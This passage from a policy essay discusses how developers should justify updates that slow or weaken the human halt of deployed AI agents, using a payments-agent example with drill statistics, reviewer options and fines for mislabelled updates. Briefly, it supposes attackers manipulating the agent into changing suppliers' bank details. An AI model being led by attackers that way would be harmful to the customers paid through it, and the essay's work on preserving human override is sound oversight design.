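The percentages are debatable, and the trials measure only how often a halt fails. The developer would still have to show that the other measures stayed within their margins.

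An internal board is quick and understands the product, but its members work for the company that wants to release the update. The board should record any dissent and name the person who accepts the risk. A verifier is more independent, though less so if the developer chooses and pays it. A regulator can act for the public but is likely to be the slowest of the three, so it should handle only the most dangerous updates.

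Any outside reviewer needs a deadline. Letting an update go out whenever a verifier hadn't answered within 30 days would move the burden of persuasion back to the objector every time verifiers were busy, but treating silence as refusal could let a backlog block good updates for months. In the middle row, a fair compromise would let the developer transfer the case to another approved verifier after 30 days, at the first verifier's expense.

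### What runs in the meantime

The old version should normally stay in use until someone approves the new one. Zhang and colleagues build this into their procedure and note that the old model needs no test against itself because the difference is zero by definition. That holds only if the developer has kept the exact model, software and settings, because an old version rebuilt from memory is another update.

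If the old version can't continue, the developer could release the new one with tight limits, such as a low cap on payments. It might also offer the new version to a few customers who agree to a weaker halt, which would provide real data for the decision.

#### Urgent security fixes

Suppose attackers learn how to make the payments agent change suppliers' bank details. The only quick repair sends every instruction through a checking service, so halting the agent takes 20 seconds instead of 5. The developer should release the repair immediately, because waiting for approval would leave customers exposed.

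When a security fix makes a deployed AI system slower to halt, the developer should have to tell customers about the slower halt on the day of release, leave unrelated changes out of the release, and file a full justification within 14 days. If the reviewer rejects the justification, the developer should have to restore the faster halt by a set date or suspend the feature that attackers were exploiting, because returning to the old version would reopen the security hole.

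California's recommendations on emergency shutdowns follow a similar sequence. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a state order would take effect immediately while a court reviewed it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order when the danger passed, and investigate afterwards.

Developers will be tempted to call ordinary updates urgent. Publishing how often each developer uses the urgency exception would help, since one that labelled 40 of its 50 updates urgent would face questions about it.

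### Splitting and mislabelling

A developer could divide one large impairment into several small ones. Comparing each version with the first approved one catches this if the losses affect the same measure, but can miss losses spread over different measures. Suppose one update lowers the share of halts that succeed from 100% to 98%, and another lowers the share of instructions a successful halt reaches from 100% to 98%. Each update stays within a 2% margin, but together they reduce the share of instructions that can be stopped to about 96% (0.98 × 0.98). The reviewer therefore needs to consider the combined effect, and linked changes should count as one, as they do at American nuclear plants.

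Mislabelling is harder to detect. A developer might remove a confirmation step and call the change a bug fix. Usama and Qadir's published hash would help because the developer couldn't later rewrite the update's stated purpose. They also show how to combine the results for a series of updates into a limit on the total change outside every stated scope.

The penalty for mislabelling an update has to reflect the chance of getting caught. If mislabelling saves a developer $50,000 and reviewers detect one case in ten, a fine below $500,000 leaves the developer better off on average. Random checks would raise the detection rate and allow smaller fines. For a company that releases every week, losing the right to screen its own updates might hurt more than a fine.

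If a developer promptly reports an honest mistake, it should have to correct the mistake but not pay a fine, or developers will stop looking for mistakes. Employees are most likely to know that someone split a change on purpose. CalMatters reports that California's panel would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which would make deliberate splits easier to uncover.

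### Other modifiers, small firms and scarce reviewers

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) leaves out companies that build products on another developer's model, but such companies can weaken an override just as badly. The duty to justify a change should therefore apply to the original developer, resellers, and any deployer that edits the system's instructions.

A model's developer can't test the halt in every product built on the model. When the developer retrains the model, it should notify the companies that build on it and keep the old version available long enough for them to run their own halt drills. A company that modifies its product should in turn tell the customers who rely on the product's halt.

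Paperwork costs small firms a larger share of their revenue. Four justifications a year at $5,000 each would cost $20,000, which is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $100 million but 4% for one that earns $500,000. Small firms should not be fully exempt, because their agents can empty a customer's account as fast as a large firm's can. Instead, regulators or cloud companies should supply ready-made drills and a standard one-page form.

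Developers may object that a justification reveals trade secrets or helps attackers find the stop controls. The customer needs to know how long a halt takes and how much it stops, but only the verifier also needs to know how the credentials work. Access has been a problem before. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the testing organisation METR had only "limited access" for a 2024 evaluation. Under California's recommendations, licensed verifiers would get sufficient access to the models and give regulators their unredacted findings.

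There may not be enough verifiers. California has two new laws meant to build up the profession. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) says that SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Until there are more verifiers, they should concentrate on the cases in the bottom two rows of the table above and check a small random sample of the rest.

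### Deciding the payments update

The payments developer's justification might read as follows. The halt figures and the $10,000 saving come from the earlier examples, and the other figures are newly invented.

- **Change:** The agent can pass work to a currency service and a service that checks bank details.
- **Purpose:** Suppliers get paid a day sooner, which saves the company $10,000 a year.
- **Effect on override:** Compared with the first approved version, a halt takes 4 minutes instead of 5 seconds and stops 94% of pending instructions instead of 100%. The company can recover 60% of released payments instead of 90%. One person can halt the agent, as before. In 149 drills at busy and quiet times, every halt finished within five minutes and none within one.
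- **Alternatives:** Each service could hold an instruction for 10 seconds before acting, so that a halt would reach it in time. This would preserve $9,000 of the saving but take three more weeks to build.
- **Safeguards:** The screen will list the payments that have gone out since the halt, so that the clerk can telephone the banks.
- **Way back:** For 90 days, the company can return to the old version within an hour. The developer has rehearsed this twice.

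The company adds that its clerk has caught three forged invoices of about $200,000 in the past five years while they were waiting for payment. That is 0.6 a year. If a forged invoice is as likely as any other to escape a halt, the update has about a 3.6% chance a year of letting one through (0.6 × 6%). Fraudsters usually empty an account quickly, so the company shouldn't count on recovering the money. The update would save $10,000 but risk losing $200,000, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of that loss is below 5%.

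But the evidence is inconclusive, because three cases in five years is a small sample. The 95% upper limit for a count of three is 7.75, or 1.55 a year, which would raise the probability to about 9%.

Under the lenient version of the rule, the developer only has to produce the evidence, and an objector has to show that the update does more harm than good. The justification is complete and the best estimate is below 5%, so the developer's board approves the update. Before the release, the company learns about the 4-minute halt and can decline the update or require a second signature on large payments.

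Under the strict version, the developer also bears the burden of persuasion, and a verifier decides. The verifier refuses the update because the upper estimate is well above 5%, so the company keeps the old version. The developer's own alternative is a further reason to refuse, since it would deliver most of the saving without the 4-minute halt.

Three weeks later the developer returns with the 10-second hold. A halt now takes 8 seconds, and no payment escapes in 149 new drills, so the developer can rule out a failure rate of 2% with 95% confidence. Even with 1.55 forged invoices a year, the probability of losing a payment to one is at most about 3.1%. The saving is now $9,000, which lowers the limit to 4.5%, but the probability is still below it, so the verifier approves the update. Multiplying two 95% estimates guarantees only 90% confidence in the result. A verifier that wanted 95% overall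 would need 183 drills with no escaped payment, and the maximum probability would then be about 3.5%, which is also below the limit.

The strict version costs the company about $575 in savings during the three-week delay and $1,000 a year afterwards, but lets it keep the ability to halt the agent in seconds. The lenient version is still defensible here because the company bears the losses and can refuse the update. If the same agent paid pensions, the strict version should apply, because the people who lost money would have had no say in the update.
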